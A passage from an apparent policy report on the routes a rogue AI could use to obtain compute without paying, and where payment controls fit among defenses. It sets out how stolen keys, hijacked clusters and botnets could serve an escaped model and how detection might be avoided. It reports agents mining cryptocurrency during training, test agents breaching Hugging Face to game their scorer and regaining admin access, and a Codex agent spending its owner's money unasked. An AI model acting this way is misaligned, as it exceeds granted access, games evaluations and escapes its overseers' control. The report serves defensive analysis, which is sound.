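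There is better evidence that the trade is growing. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026) reports that Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence team said the team saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026, but that a real ecosystem was now emerging. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during the year. This suggests that demand grew faster than supply, or that criminals had got better at making money from each account. Either way, stolen access was still scarce enough to have some value.

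### How long a stolen key lasts

The known thefts lasted from hours to weeks. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, it reaches a spending cap, or its credit runs out. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, and Google thinks these probably happened because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. The service kept running by getting more keys. A rogue AI could do the same if it had another key ready before the last one failed.

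An AI would need 17 or 18 keys a year if each lasted three weeks, as METR's did, or about 183 if each lasted two days. Finding that many may not be especially difficult for an AI that is good at hacking. The Daily Perspective reports that researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed on the internet. But criminals are looking for the same keys, and when several of them use one, the owner is more likely to notice the increased use. Some keys will also have low limits or give access only to weak models.

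The AI could make each stolen key last longer by using less than a reseller does. If it had spent $100 a day, it would have used less than half a percent of what the thief took from METR, and a company with a large AI budget might never have noticed. The same spending would have been obvious to the Mexican company within a couple of days. Small thefts from large customers are therefore the most promising way for an AI to use hosted models without paying, but they are also the least likely to be recorded.

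The provider could still find the AI by looking at what it sends. An agent that depends on a hosted model has to send the model enough information to choose the next step, often including the agent's goals and what it has done so far. If the agent moves to another key with the same provider, it will probably send much of the same information again. Sysdig read thousands of thieves' prompts in 2024 because the thieves hadn't checked whether the stolen accounts kept records of prompts. AI companies could look for a rogue agent's prompts across all their customers' accounts, although customers who have paid for privacy might object.

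## Hijacked machines and botnets

A rogue AI could put its own weights on a hijacked machine, which it can't do with a stolen API key. Most of what is known about hijacked machines comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Mining means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for new coins, so these criminals are stealing compute. Their cases give some idea of how much compute an intruder can take and how long the intruder can keep it, although few of them involved running an AI model.

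### Machines started on stolen accounts

In November 2025 an intruder used stolen login details to start machines that mined cryptocurrency in the accounts of several customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder getting in. The intruder set up groups of machines that were meant to start at 20 and could grow to 999, and requested GPUs of the kinds companies use for AI for some of the groups.

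The 999 was only a setting, and AWS doesn't say how many machines the intruder obtained. Every account has quotas, and the intruder kept starting machines until the account reached them. A rogue AI would therefore get much more compute from the account of a company that already runs AI than from one with a GPU quota of zero. The GPU groups also used spot machines, which are spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. A copy of an AI running on a spot machine could lose it even if nobody had noticed the theft.

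Victims' cloud bills are a better guide to scale. Microsoft has seen cryptojacking attacks that cost the targeted organizations more than $300,000 in compute fees. The U.S. Agency for International Development was charged nearly $500,000 after intruders took over one administrator account, according to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the cloud price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, $500,000 pays for 125,000 to 167,000 GPU-hours, or 14 to 19 A100s running for a year. An AI trying to survive would need only one or two. However, much of the USAID bill may have been for machines without GPUs.

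Ukrainian police have described thefts from far more accounts. In January 2024 they announced the arrest of a man who they said had broken into 1,500 accounts at an American company, starting by 2021, and created more than a million virtual computers, according to The Hacker News (2024). The company went to Europol, the EU's police agency, in January 2023. In 2025, police accused another man of using more than 5,000 accounts at a hosting company to mine cryptocurrency. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company lost an estimated $4.5 million, or about $900 an account. That would rent an A100 GPU for 225 to 300 hours, but this company rented out web servers, most of which have no GPU.

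Both men are accused of working at this scale for a long time, but each needed many accounts. A newly hijacked account may last only briefly. Microsoft describes large campaigns in which intruders used stolen student and pay-as-you-go accounts to run short-lived virtual machines. Miners lose little when a machine disappears, because they can carry on elsewhere. But a rogue AI would have to copy its weights to the next machine and load them again. At 100 MB a second, copying the 119 GB model from Palisade's tests takes about 20 minutes. That delay is tolerable if the AI moves once a week, but not if it moves every hour.

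Cloud companies also block some of these thefts. Unit 42 studied a mining operation that it believed had been running on stolen AWS accounts for at least two years. The operation found and used credentials within five minutes after they appeared on a public code-sharing site. But AWS automatically restricts many of the credentials it finds exposed, and Unit 42 had to remove that restriction from its own test account to watch what the intruder did next. The restriction doesn't help when an intruder gets credentials from somewhere AWS doesn't check.

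The spending alerts and caps that work against stolen API keys should also work here, except against an intruder who uses machines the owner has already bought or rented.

### Hijacked GPU clusters

The largest known thefts of this kind involved Ray, a free program that divides AI work among many machines. Its developers intend it for private networks, but many users leave it open to the internet. Oligo Security, which sells software that protects running programs, reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters and that most of their machines had GPUs. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates the thefts from September 2023 to March 2024 and calls them the first known attacks on AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

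Oligo Security estimated that the machines and compute that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. Oligo did not give a GPU count, but it quotes a top cloud price of $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. If each had eight GPUs, that would be about 9,300 GPUs, nearly as many as the ten thousand used earlier as an example of a small training cluster.

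The real figure was probably lower. Oligo had an interest in reporting a large number, and "might have been compromised" covers machines that nobody used. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the attackers would still have had about 93 GPUs, enough to run 93 copies of a model that fits on one. That would be a serious foothold for a rogue AI, but of little use for training a successor, because the GPUs belonged to hundreds of owners in different places, and a large training run needs very fast links between its machines.

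It is also unclear whether the attackers used the GPUs heavily for most of the time they had access. Some of the machines had been compromised for at least seven months, but the first miner that Oligo noticed was installed in late February 2024, about a month before the company published its findings. Seven months on one GPU comes to about 5,000 GPU-hours, so an AI that could keep each machine that long would need fewer than two a year to keep one copy running.

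A second campaign came to light in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo think it may have been running since September 2024. Its largest known victim had a cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. That works out at about $3,000 a machine, or 34 cents an hour, roughly a tenth of the rental price of an A100, so most of the machines must have been ordinary servers rather than AI machines. The attackers did look for A100s and found some in other clusters, though Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many.

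They also found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were honeypots, so the total is not a count of GPUs that an attacker could hijack.

Counts for other AI programs are much smaller. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, often runs on powerful GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* found just over 1,000 ComfyUI servers exposed to the internet, excluding honeypots. Attackers were already using the ones they could break into to mine cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News (2026). Compare the Cloud's *Open-Source AI Servers Hijacked with Cryptominers and Infostealers for Over a Year* reports on a similar campaign against OpenWebUI, which lets people chat with AI models through a web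 page. Researchers found 98 OpenWebUI servers with no login and more than 2,000 that let anyone register. Some of these probably have no GPU, because OpenWebUI can also connect to hosted models.

If every exposed ComfyUI server had one suitable GPU and an AI took them all, it would have about 720,000 GPU-hours a month. That would run a thousand small copies but is only a tenth of what ten thousand GPUs provide. These counts suggest that at least hundreds and perhaps thousands of vulnerable GPU servers exist, but they don't establish the exact number, which is probably the main limit on replication by hacking.

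A rogue AI would also have to compete for hijacked machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw several criminal groups fighting over the same Ray clusters and shutting down each other's cryptocurrency miners. Criminals also exploit new flaws quickly. After one widespread software flaw was disclosed in late 2025, miners appeared on vulnerable machines within about 48 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). An AI that hacked no better than these groups would get only a share of what they now take.

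### Why mining figures overstate AI compute

Mining suits a scattered collection of weak machines. Each one makes its own guesses at a mathematical puzzle and reports only the useful results, so it hardly needs to communicate with the others. If a slow machine goes offline, the miner loses only its small contribution. Monero, the cryptocurrency in several of these cases, is designed for mining on ordinary processors.

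A language model is much harder to run on hijacked machines than a cryptocurrency miner. All the weights have to be in memory somewhere, and if they are spread over several machines, those machines have to exchange results for every token the model generates. A thousand servers with 4 GB of memory each could mine Monero, but none of them could hold gpt-oss-120b on its own.

The number of machines in a mining case can therefore be misleading. The man arrested in Ukraine in 2024 had mined about $2 million in cryptocurrency, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. Divided among a million virtual computers, that is about $2 each over at least two years. Most were probably tiny or short-lived, and there is no sign that a million ever ran at once.

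The value of the coins is no better as a measure, and it can err in the other direction by greatly understating how much compute the thief used. Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero* describes a 2021 theft in which the victim's bill was 56 times what the thief earned. The bill, the machine type and the number of hours are all more useful, but reports seldom give all three.

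A rogue AI could still spend mined coins on better hardware. At the spot price of about $1.90 an hour, $2 million would rent 120 H100s for a year. If the AI controlled many weak machines, mining coins to rent GPUs might work much better than trying to run its weights on those machines, but it would then have to pay for compute.

### How large botnets are

Most botnets consist of home computers and other household devices. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a network of infected Windows computers associated with more than 19 million internet addresses. The number of computers was probably much smaller, because a home's internet address can change many times over several years. That September the department announced a court-authorized operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, including home routers, cameras, video recorders and storage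 drives. Google said in a 2025 lawsuit that the BadBox 2.0 botnet had infected over ten million Android devices, such as cheap television boxes.

Criminals used these botnets mainly to disguise where internet traffic came from, commit advertising fraud or overwhelm websites. A router or camera can do these things because they require only an internet connection. But such devices usually have well under a gigabyte of memory, most of it already in use. The 911 S5 computers would have been far more useful for AI, since an ordinary home computer has 8 or 16 GB of memory and some have good graphics cards.

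### Splitting a model across many devices

A model too big for one device can be split across several. A language model's layers run in order, so the first device can hold the first few layers, the second device the next few, and so on. Each device runs its layers and sends the result to the next device. The model generates text one token at a time and can't start a token until the previous one is finished, so the calculation has to pass through all the devices in turn for every token.

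Suppose that each device can spare 8 GB of memory and that each hop between devices takes 50 milliseconds. Both figures are assumptions, and the first is generous for a home computer that somebody is using. The 119 GB model would then need

$$\frac{119}{8} \approx 15 \text{ devices}, \qquad 15 \times 0.05 = 0.75 \text{ seconds per token}$$

The same calculation gives very different results for other models and devices:

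| Model | Memory each device can spare | Devices needed | Delay per token | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 GB | 8 GB | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 119 GB | 8 GB | 15 | 0.75 seconds | 12.5 minutes |
| 119 GB | 100 MB, as on a router | 1,190 | 60 seconds | 17 hours |
| 10 TB | 8 GB | 1,250 | 62.5 seconds | 17 hours |

A thousand tokens is about 750 words. An AI agent may write tens of thousands of tokens on a single task, so on 15 home computers it would be slow but could still get work done over a day. On routers, or with a 10 TB model, the same agent would take a week to write 10,000 tokens. At that speed, it could hardly run a business or react to anyone trying to shut it down.

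The table counts only the delay between devices. Calculation on home computers without GPUs might add about half a second per token for the 119 GB model. But guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip through the devices could make the model two or three times faster.

The distance between machines also matters a great deal. Machines in the same data centre can pass data to each other in under a millisecond. At half a millisecond a hop, a chain of 1,250 machines would add only about 0.6 seconds of delay per token. Even without GPUs, the hijacked Ray cluster of a thousand ordinary servers might therefore be more useful to a rogue AI than a botnet with a hundred times as many devices.

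### The limit set by bandwidth

Delay limits how fast one piece of text can grow. Bandwidth limits how much text the whole chain can process, counting every conversation or agent that it is running at the same time. The commenter in the 2024 LessWrong discussion who thought ordinary data-centre links would be borderline had worked this out for a model of about 10 TB divided among 20 eight-GPU servers. The commenter assumed that the result passed from one server to the next was a list of 32,768 numbers, each taking one byte, so every token needed about 32 kB. A data-centre link of 1 GB a second could then carry

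$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ kB/s}}{32 \text{ kB}} \approx 30{,}000 \text{ tokens a second}$$

The commenter halved this to 15,000 to allow for a link that doesn't always run at full speed. At that rate, the GPUs would do useful work at roughly 20% to 25% of their capacity. That would be wasteful for a company paying for them, but much less of a problem for an AI that had stolen them. The commenter warned that bandwidth could be a much tighter limit with other models or worse links.

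Home connections are far slower, particularly for sending data. Assuming an upload speed of 2.5 MB a second, one device could pass on about 78 tokens a second. Delay limits a single agent on the 15-device chain to 1.3 tokens a second, so the chain would have to run nearly 60 streams of text at once to use all the bandwidth. A botnet might therefore be better at running many slow agents than a few fast ones, as long as the devices had enough spare memory to keep track of them all.

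Reading is a bigger problem than writing. An agent has to read web pages, computer code and its own notes, and every token it reads also has to pass down the chain. At 78 tokens a second, a 50,000-token document takes nearly 11 minutes to read. Smaller models would read faster because they pass shorter lists between devices.

People have run large models across the internet. Petals, a system that lets volunteers pool their GPUs, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at about one token a second, according to its developers in 2022. They later reported up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model. These speeds are close to what the delay calculation predicts for a short chain of devices. But the volunteers had GPUs and wanted the system to work, whereas botnet devices mostly lack a suitable GPU, and their owners may switch them off at any time.

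A chain stops working when any device in it goes offline. If each of 15 home computers is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. A chain of 1,250 devices would be fully online only 29% of the time, even if each device was online 99.9% of the time. An AI could keep spare devices holding the same layers, as Petals does, but it would then need two or three times as many devices and a way to switch between them quickly.

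A large enough botnet could make up for some of this. If a million home computers could each spare 8 GB, they would have room for more than 60,000 copies of the 119 GB model, each generating about one token per second. Nobody has shown that anything like this works on hijacked devices, and the owners would notice that their computers had become very slow.

### Capable models are getting smaller

All of these calculations depend on the size of the model, and models of a given ability have been shrinking. Puri (2026) compared the benchmark scores of more than 5,000 open models in *Small models, big threats*. The size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and the sizes needed to reach the other scores he tested also fell substantially.

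If the model size needed for some dangerous ability fell at the same rate, a 1 TB model could match a 10 TB model a year later, and a 100 GB model could match it the year after that. If each device could spare 8 GB, the chain would shrink from 1,250 devices to 125 and then to 13, and the delay per token would fall from about a minute to about 0.65 seconds. After another year or two, the model would fit on a single home computer and wouldn't need a chain.

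The trend probably can't be applied so directly. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on benchmarks without making them as useful as their scores suggest. The best model in his data scored only 52%, so the trend comes from fairly weak models, and the newest Llama models he includes date from 2024. The models needed for long tasks, such as breaking into a network, may not shrink as quickly as those needed for short test questions.

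In Palisade's 2026 experiments, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The difference could be partly luck, but the smaller model was not obviously worse, and it needed half as many GPUs. Its weights would take up about 14 GB if compressed to half a byte per parameter, small enough to fit on a good gaming card with some room to spare.

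Small models may also be enough to earn money by crime. Puri estimated the compute needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real ones, and found that ten V100s would be enough for any of them. V100s are data-centre GPUs on sale since 2017, and a buyer could get ten second-hand for thousands of dollars. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the work, which he admits isn't fully proven.

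The trend helps small rogue AIs more than large ones. An AI with 10 TB of weights stays that size even if somebody else releases a better small model. It could compress its weights, but would probably lose some of its abilities. It could also train a small model to imitate it, but that takes compute, and the small model may not share its goals. An AI that was already small wouldn't need to do either, and it will be able to run on more machines as people buy better computers.

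### How long hijacked machines last

Owners and cloud companies often catch cryptojacking by detecting the mining itself. AWS detected the November 2025 campaign partly from connections to known mining services, and it recommends software that also recognizes mining programs. Neither method would detect a rogue AI running a model. But AWS also noticed that the stolen credentials were being used from an unusual place and for unusual actions, and similar signs might still expose a rogue AI.

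Intruders who use few of a machine's resources can stay for a long time. Google Cloud describes one spy group that went undetected on victims' servers for at least 18 months and another that kept access to a victim for more than two years. Both were stealing data, which takes hardly any compute. The OpenWebUI campaign is a closer comparison to a rogue AI because it used AI servers for mining. The campaign as a whole lasted over a year, but the attackers may have lost individual servers much sooner.

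Most reports have the same limitation. A cryptocurrency mining campaign can last for years even as it loses machines and gains new ones. A rogue AI running on one machine could also survive this turnover if it always had a second machine ready, but a model split across many devices would be hard to keep running. If each device lasted ten days on average, a model split across 15 devices would lose one every 16 hours on average, and one split across 1,250 would lose one about every 12 minutes.

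Shutting down the accounts that attackers use to manage a campaign has had little lasting effect. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported the second Ray campaign to GitLab, a code-hosting service that the attackers were using to distribute their software. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they were using its competitor GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours. Removing the accounts did not clean the hijacked clusters, which only the clusters' owners could do.

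Police operations that seize control of the botnet can do much more damage. In the September 2024 case, the FBI took over the attackers' servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malicious software on the infected devices. A rogue AI running on those devices would have lost all of them almost at once. But such operations take a long time to happen. The Justice Department says 911 S5 operated from 2014 to 2022. A botnet can also recover afterwards, as Emotet did.

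## Incidents in which AI agents took compute or access

People committed the thefts described in the last two sections, but since 2025, AI companies and their customers have reported a few cases in which an AI agent took compute or access that nobody had given it.

### Mining on training GPUs

The clearest case of an agent misusing GPUs happened on the machines that were training it. The agent was ROME, a model for programming and other tasks with many steps. Its developers trained it on Alibaba's cloud, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and there were also attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

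The agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one episode it also opened a remote-access channel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Neither was part of any task it had been given. When alerts first flagged suspicious traffic, the developers suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the developers compared the times with their training records. They found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

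The agent didn't need to pay for compute, because the developers had already provided the GPUs. They say the mining took compute away from training and raised their costs, but they don't give the number of GPUs, hours or coins. Their account of the incident doesn't mention a wallet, payment or billing account, so it isn't evidence that the agent received money or had a use for it. They describe the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning. They responded by training the model on examples of agents that kept to safe actions, but they don't say when the mining stopped.

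A rogue AI might mine cryptocurrency on stolen machines to pay for compute elsewhere, but it would earn far less than those machines cost to rent. At the ratio in the 2021 theft from an Amazon customer, it would have to mine on 56 stolen machines to rent one similar machine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

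Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

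Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on attempts to find the answers. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a better score, and neither suggests that they were looking for somewhere else to run.

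The incident is also an example of displacement. In late June, agents took over an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same kind of service.

### What the agents gained

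The agents gained some computing capacity as well as data and credentials. OpenAI says they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

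| System | Ability to run programs | Data and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Commands on 41 servers, full control of at least one machine, and a new program with high privileges on a connected cluster | Four private code repositories, five customer datasets and credentials for internal systems |
| A customer's sandbox at Modal | Full control inside the sandbox, which the agents used as a relay | A 731 MB private file, downloaded from a Hugging Face user's account |
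| An account at an unnamed storage company | None reported | Space for attack tools and stolen credentials |
| OpenAI's own systems | Administrator control of a cluster | Login tokens for several internal services |

The agents used the servers mainly to find more data and credentials and to get further into Hugging Face's network. OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't mention GPUs on the machines the agents took over or describe a model running there, so what they took can't be expressed in GPU-hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the incident "unauthorized resource acquisition". That is accurate if access counts as a resource, but it could suggest that the agents had collected hardware to run on.

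The Modal sandbox incident most closely resembles the thefts from cloud customers, because a customer had rented the sandbox. The agents used it to relay requests and run code. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports what this cost the customer. Modal said its own platform hadn't been breached.

In a smaller incident in May, during unrelated research, an agent used a login token that someone had left exposed on the internet to set up a small web program on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

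Neither report on the break-in describes the agents paying for anything. The agents got in through software flaws and with credentials people had left exposed, including 14 in a single public dataset. METR says they also tried to create accounts, and OpenAI told METR it hadn't seen any attempt succeed. Opening an account is a step in buying compute, but an ordinary Hugging Face account is free, so a payment control probably wouldn't have stopped these attempts.

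On 19 July, some of the agents got credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and set up load balancers, which direct internet traffic to machines. Cloud companies normally charge for load balancers, so the agents added slightly to OpenAI's bill. No card check could have prevented this, because OpenAI was already a paying customer.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Their activity had already fallen sharply on 12 July, when many of the test runs ended at about the same time for reasons METR couldn't determine. These included the runs of every agent METR had identified as a central coordinator of the attack.

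The agents depended on OpenAI's compute. They controlled machines at Hugging Face and had left a program there to carry out their instructions, but the model that chose those instructions was still running at OpenAI, so the agents stopped when OpenAI's test run ended. To keep running, a rogue AI in that position would need to copy its weights to another machine before anyone stopped the run.

The compute that OpenAI supplied was probably worth far more than anything the agents took. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company saying the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", but gives no figure. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have AI agents analyze the records, which gives some idea of how much text the tests had produced.

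OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face to react. A monitoring tool had reported suspicious activity on 27 June, before the break-in, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, 12 days after they reached the internet. It then stopped the tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

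On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. A rogue AI that kept losing machines could regain access in the same way if each copy left similar material for the next.

Most of the details about compute come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked. It hired outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. METR's investigation was more independent, but it didn't cover the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

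### When the credit runs out

According to Wiblin (2026), an agent in METR's 2026 study of AI companies whose assigned account had run out of credits found a free AI model online and used that instead.

Another agent continued its work at its owner's expense. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a July 2026 job to analyze a large number of images and videos. The developer had divided the job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and told each to keep working until its share was finished. After one session reached the limit of the developer's subscription, it wrote programs that used a key from a settings file in its working folder to send the remaining work to OpenAI's API, which charges by use.

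The developer says this led to 1,917 requests and about $453 in charges in one day. The agent had also written its programs so that they could use Google's Gemini models instead, and Google billed the developer too. The developer couldn't tell how much of Google's bill came from the agent, because an ordinary application used the same key.

Payment was essential in this incident but did not hinder the agent. OpenAI charged the developer's card automatically three times, for a total of $329.25. The card was genuine and its owner had agreed to automatic charges, so card screening had nothing to catch. The developer had also set a monthly spending limit of $600, but the bill for July came to $812.47. The developer concluded that the limit had worked in practice as an alert rather than a spend cap.

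The developer found the charges on the billing page. Codex's log didn't show the requests because separate programs had made them. The developer then stopped the agent and replaced the keys. OpenAI and Google declined to refund the charges.

This is one person's account, and nobody has independently verified it, though the developer quotes the agent's records and gives detailed billing figures. The agent may not have disobeyed its instructions, which ruled out using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the API. Another forum user thought the basic problem was that the agent had treated access to a key as permission to spend money.

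At the prices Air and colleagues give, $453 would have rented an A100 for 9 to 19 days. The agent couldn't have used the keys in the folder to rent one, because they gave access only to hosted models. Credentials in the folder for a cloud account with a GPU quota might have let it rent one.

The developer had already solved two problems for this agent that an agent with its own wallet would have to solve itself: earning the money and finding a seller who will accept it. The OpenLife agents earned hardly anything, and the program that rented servers with Bitcoin had a simulated income and a simulated seller. It is still unknown whether an agent could keep renting a GPU with its own earnings for months.

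### How typical these cases are

These cases are public because somebody chose to disclose them. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing suggests that one disclosure can prompt others, and that companies may know of incidents they haven't announced. But in an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

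Most of the cases also come from training or testing, where conditions differ from ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards, and some had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it wouldn't apply to a rogue AI, which could run without those instructions and software.

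Agents in training and testing also have less reason to look for a seller, because the developer already provides their compute. Their use of what was within reach is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they had to find their own. The cases are better evidence that agents will try another way when something blocks them, as happened at OpenAI, with the exhausted account and with the Codex subscription.

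### Running their own weights elsewhere

None of the agents in these cases is known to have run its own weights on an outside machine. ROME's training system kept the model separate from the sandboxes where its agents worked, so an agent could start a mining program without moving the model. The Codex agent used models hosted by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in doesn't describe any copying of weights. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the research model and others in the same family, but it describes this as part of containing the incident, not as a response to an attempted theft.

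The agents at Hugging Face showed that they could move files out of a company they had broken into. The private file they downloaded was 731 MB, while the weights of gpt-oss-120b are almost 90 times as large and those of the largest open-weight models are over a thousand times as large. Transferring weights that large would take longer and be easier to notice. The agents would also have had to get hold of OpenAI's weights first.

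Palisade's researchers asked models to copy themselves. The agents in these incidents were trying to finish a task or get a better score, except for ROME, whose mining had no clear purpose. None of them is known to have tried to copy itself, so the lack of self-copying is weak evidence about whether they could.

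## Where payment controls fit among the defenses

After OpenAI closed off one way its agents were getting onto the internet, the agents found another within days. A rogue AI that could no longer pay for compute would presumably look for other ways to get it. The effect of a payment control would depend on how much compute the AI needs and how much it could get without paying.

### A simple model of closing one route

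This model is only an illustration, with invented inputs. Suppose that an AI steals a steady number of GPUs each day and keeps each one until somebody notices. The number it holds at any one time is then

$$\text{GPUs held} = \text{new GPUs a day} \times \text{average days kept}$$

If it takes 20 GPUs a day from hijacked servers and keeps them for ten days, it holds 200. If it also takes 60 a day through stolen cloud accounts and keeps them for five days, it holds another 300. The unpaid routes together supply *U* = 500 GPUs, and an AI that needs *N* GPUs has to buy

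$$\max(0,\ N - U)$$

An AI that needs two GPUs buys none, so it would lose nothing even if a payment control worked perfectly. One that needs 10,000 has to buy 9,500, which would cost about $13 million a month at the H100 spot price used earlier. The results change with the assumptions:

| Assumption | GPUs from unpaid routes | Must buy if it needs 2 | Must buy if it needs 100 | Must buy if it needs 10,000 |
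|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 500 | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Better hacking doubles the number of GPUs stolen each day | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Owners notice every theft after one day | 80 | 0 | 20 | 9,920 |
| Owners secure 99% of the exposed machines and accounts | 5 | 0 | 95 | 9,995 |
| Owners do both | 0.8 | About 1 | About 99 | About 9,999 |

The AI that needs two GPUs has to pay only in the last row, where owners have become much better at preventing and noticing theft. In every row, the AI that needs 10,000 GPUs has to buy at least 90% of them. It might have to buy all of them if it wanted to train a successor, because stolen GPUs in hundreds of places are of little use for a large training run.

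Defenses against theft achieve little by themselves when the AI has plenty of money. If owners noticed every theft after a day but anyone could still rent GPUs, an AI that wanted 10,000 would steal 80 instead of 500 and rent the rest. A perfect payment control alone would limit it to the 500 stolen GPUs, and the two defenses together would limit it to 80. Even an imperfect payment control could help. If the AI still managed to rent 300 GPUs, it would have 800 including the 500 stolen ones, or 8% of what it wanted.

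The model uses the same theft rate whether or not the AI can pay, but an AI that couldn't buy GPUs would probably put more effort into stealing them. If this raised the unpaid supply by half, to 750, an AI that needed 10,000 would still be far short, but one that needed 600 would have replaced everything it used to buy.

The model also uses averages, which hide the risk of a bad day. If thefts happen at random and each yields one GPU, an AI that holds five on average will have fewer than two with probability

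$$e^{-5}(1 + 5) \approx 0.04$$

That is about 15 days a year. An AI that needed two GPUs would stop running on those days, and it couldn't then look for another machine unless a person or a simple program restarted it. Renting two H100s to cover a gap would cost $120 to $192 a day. Being able to pay could therefore protect even a small AI that usually stole enough compute, and a payment control would remove that protection.

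Smaller models reduce the number of GPUs the AI needs. A hundred copies of an AI that runs on eight GPUs need 800, so at the starting figures the AI would have to buy 300. A hundred copies of an equally capable AI that fits on one GPU need 100, so it would not have to buy any.

Stolen access to hosted models helps only with work that another model can do. Suppose an AI has 800 GPUs' worth of work and 500 stolen GPUs, and it also steals a key as valuable as METR's, which was worth at least 300 H100s while it lasted. If the hosted model can do 300 GPUs' worth of the work, the stolen GPUs are enough for the rest. But if the AI wants to run 800 copies of itself, each on its own GPU, the key doesn't help and it still has to buy 300 GPUs.

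### Which defenses affect which routes

A defense can stop a rogue AI from gaining access to compute, limit how much it gets, or shorten the time it keeps that access. Most available defenses affect only some of the routes to compute.

| Defense | Routes it affects | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment screening | Paid | Entry, and duration when a later charge fails | Indirect: banks disrupted spam and counterfeit sellers, but nobody has published a test with AI agents renting GPUs |
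| Identity checks | Paid, free trials | Entry, and amount if sellers combine their records | AI models had trouble with such checks up to 2025; evidence on newer models is lacking |
| Spend caps | Stolen API keys and cloud accounts | Amount | Real bills show how much a cap could save, but one developer's $600 limit didn't stop his agent |
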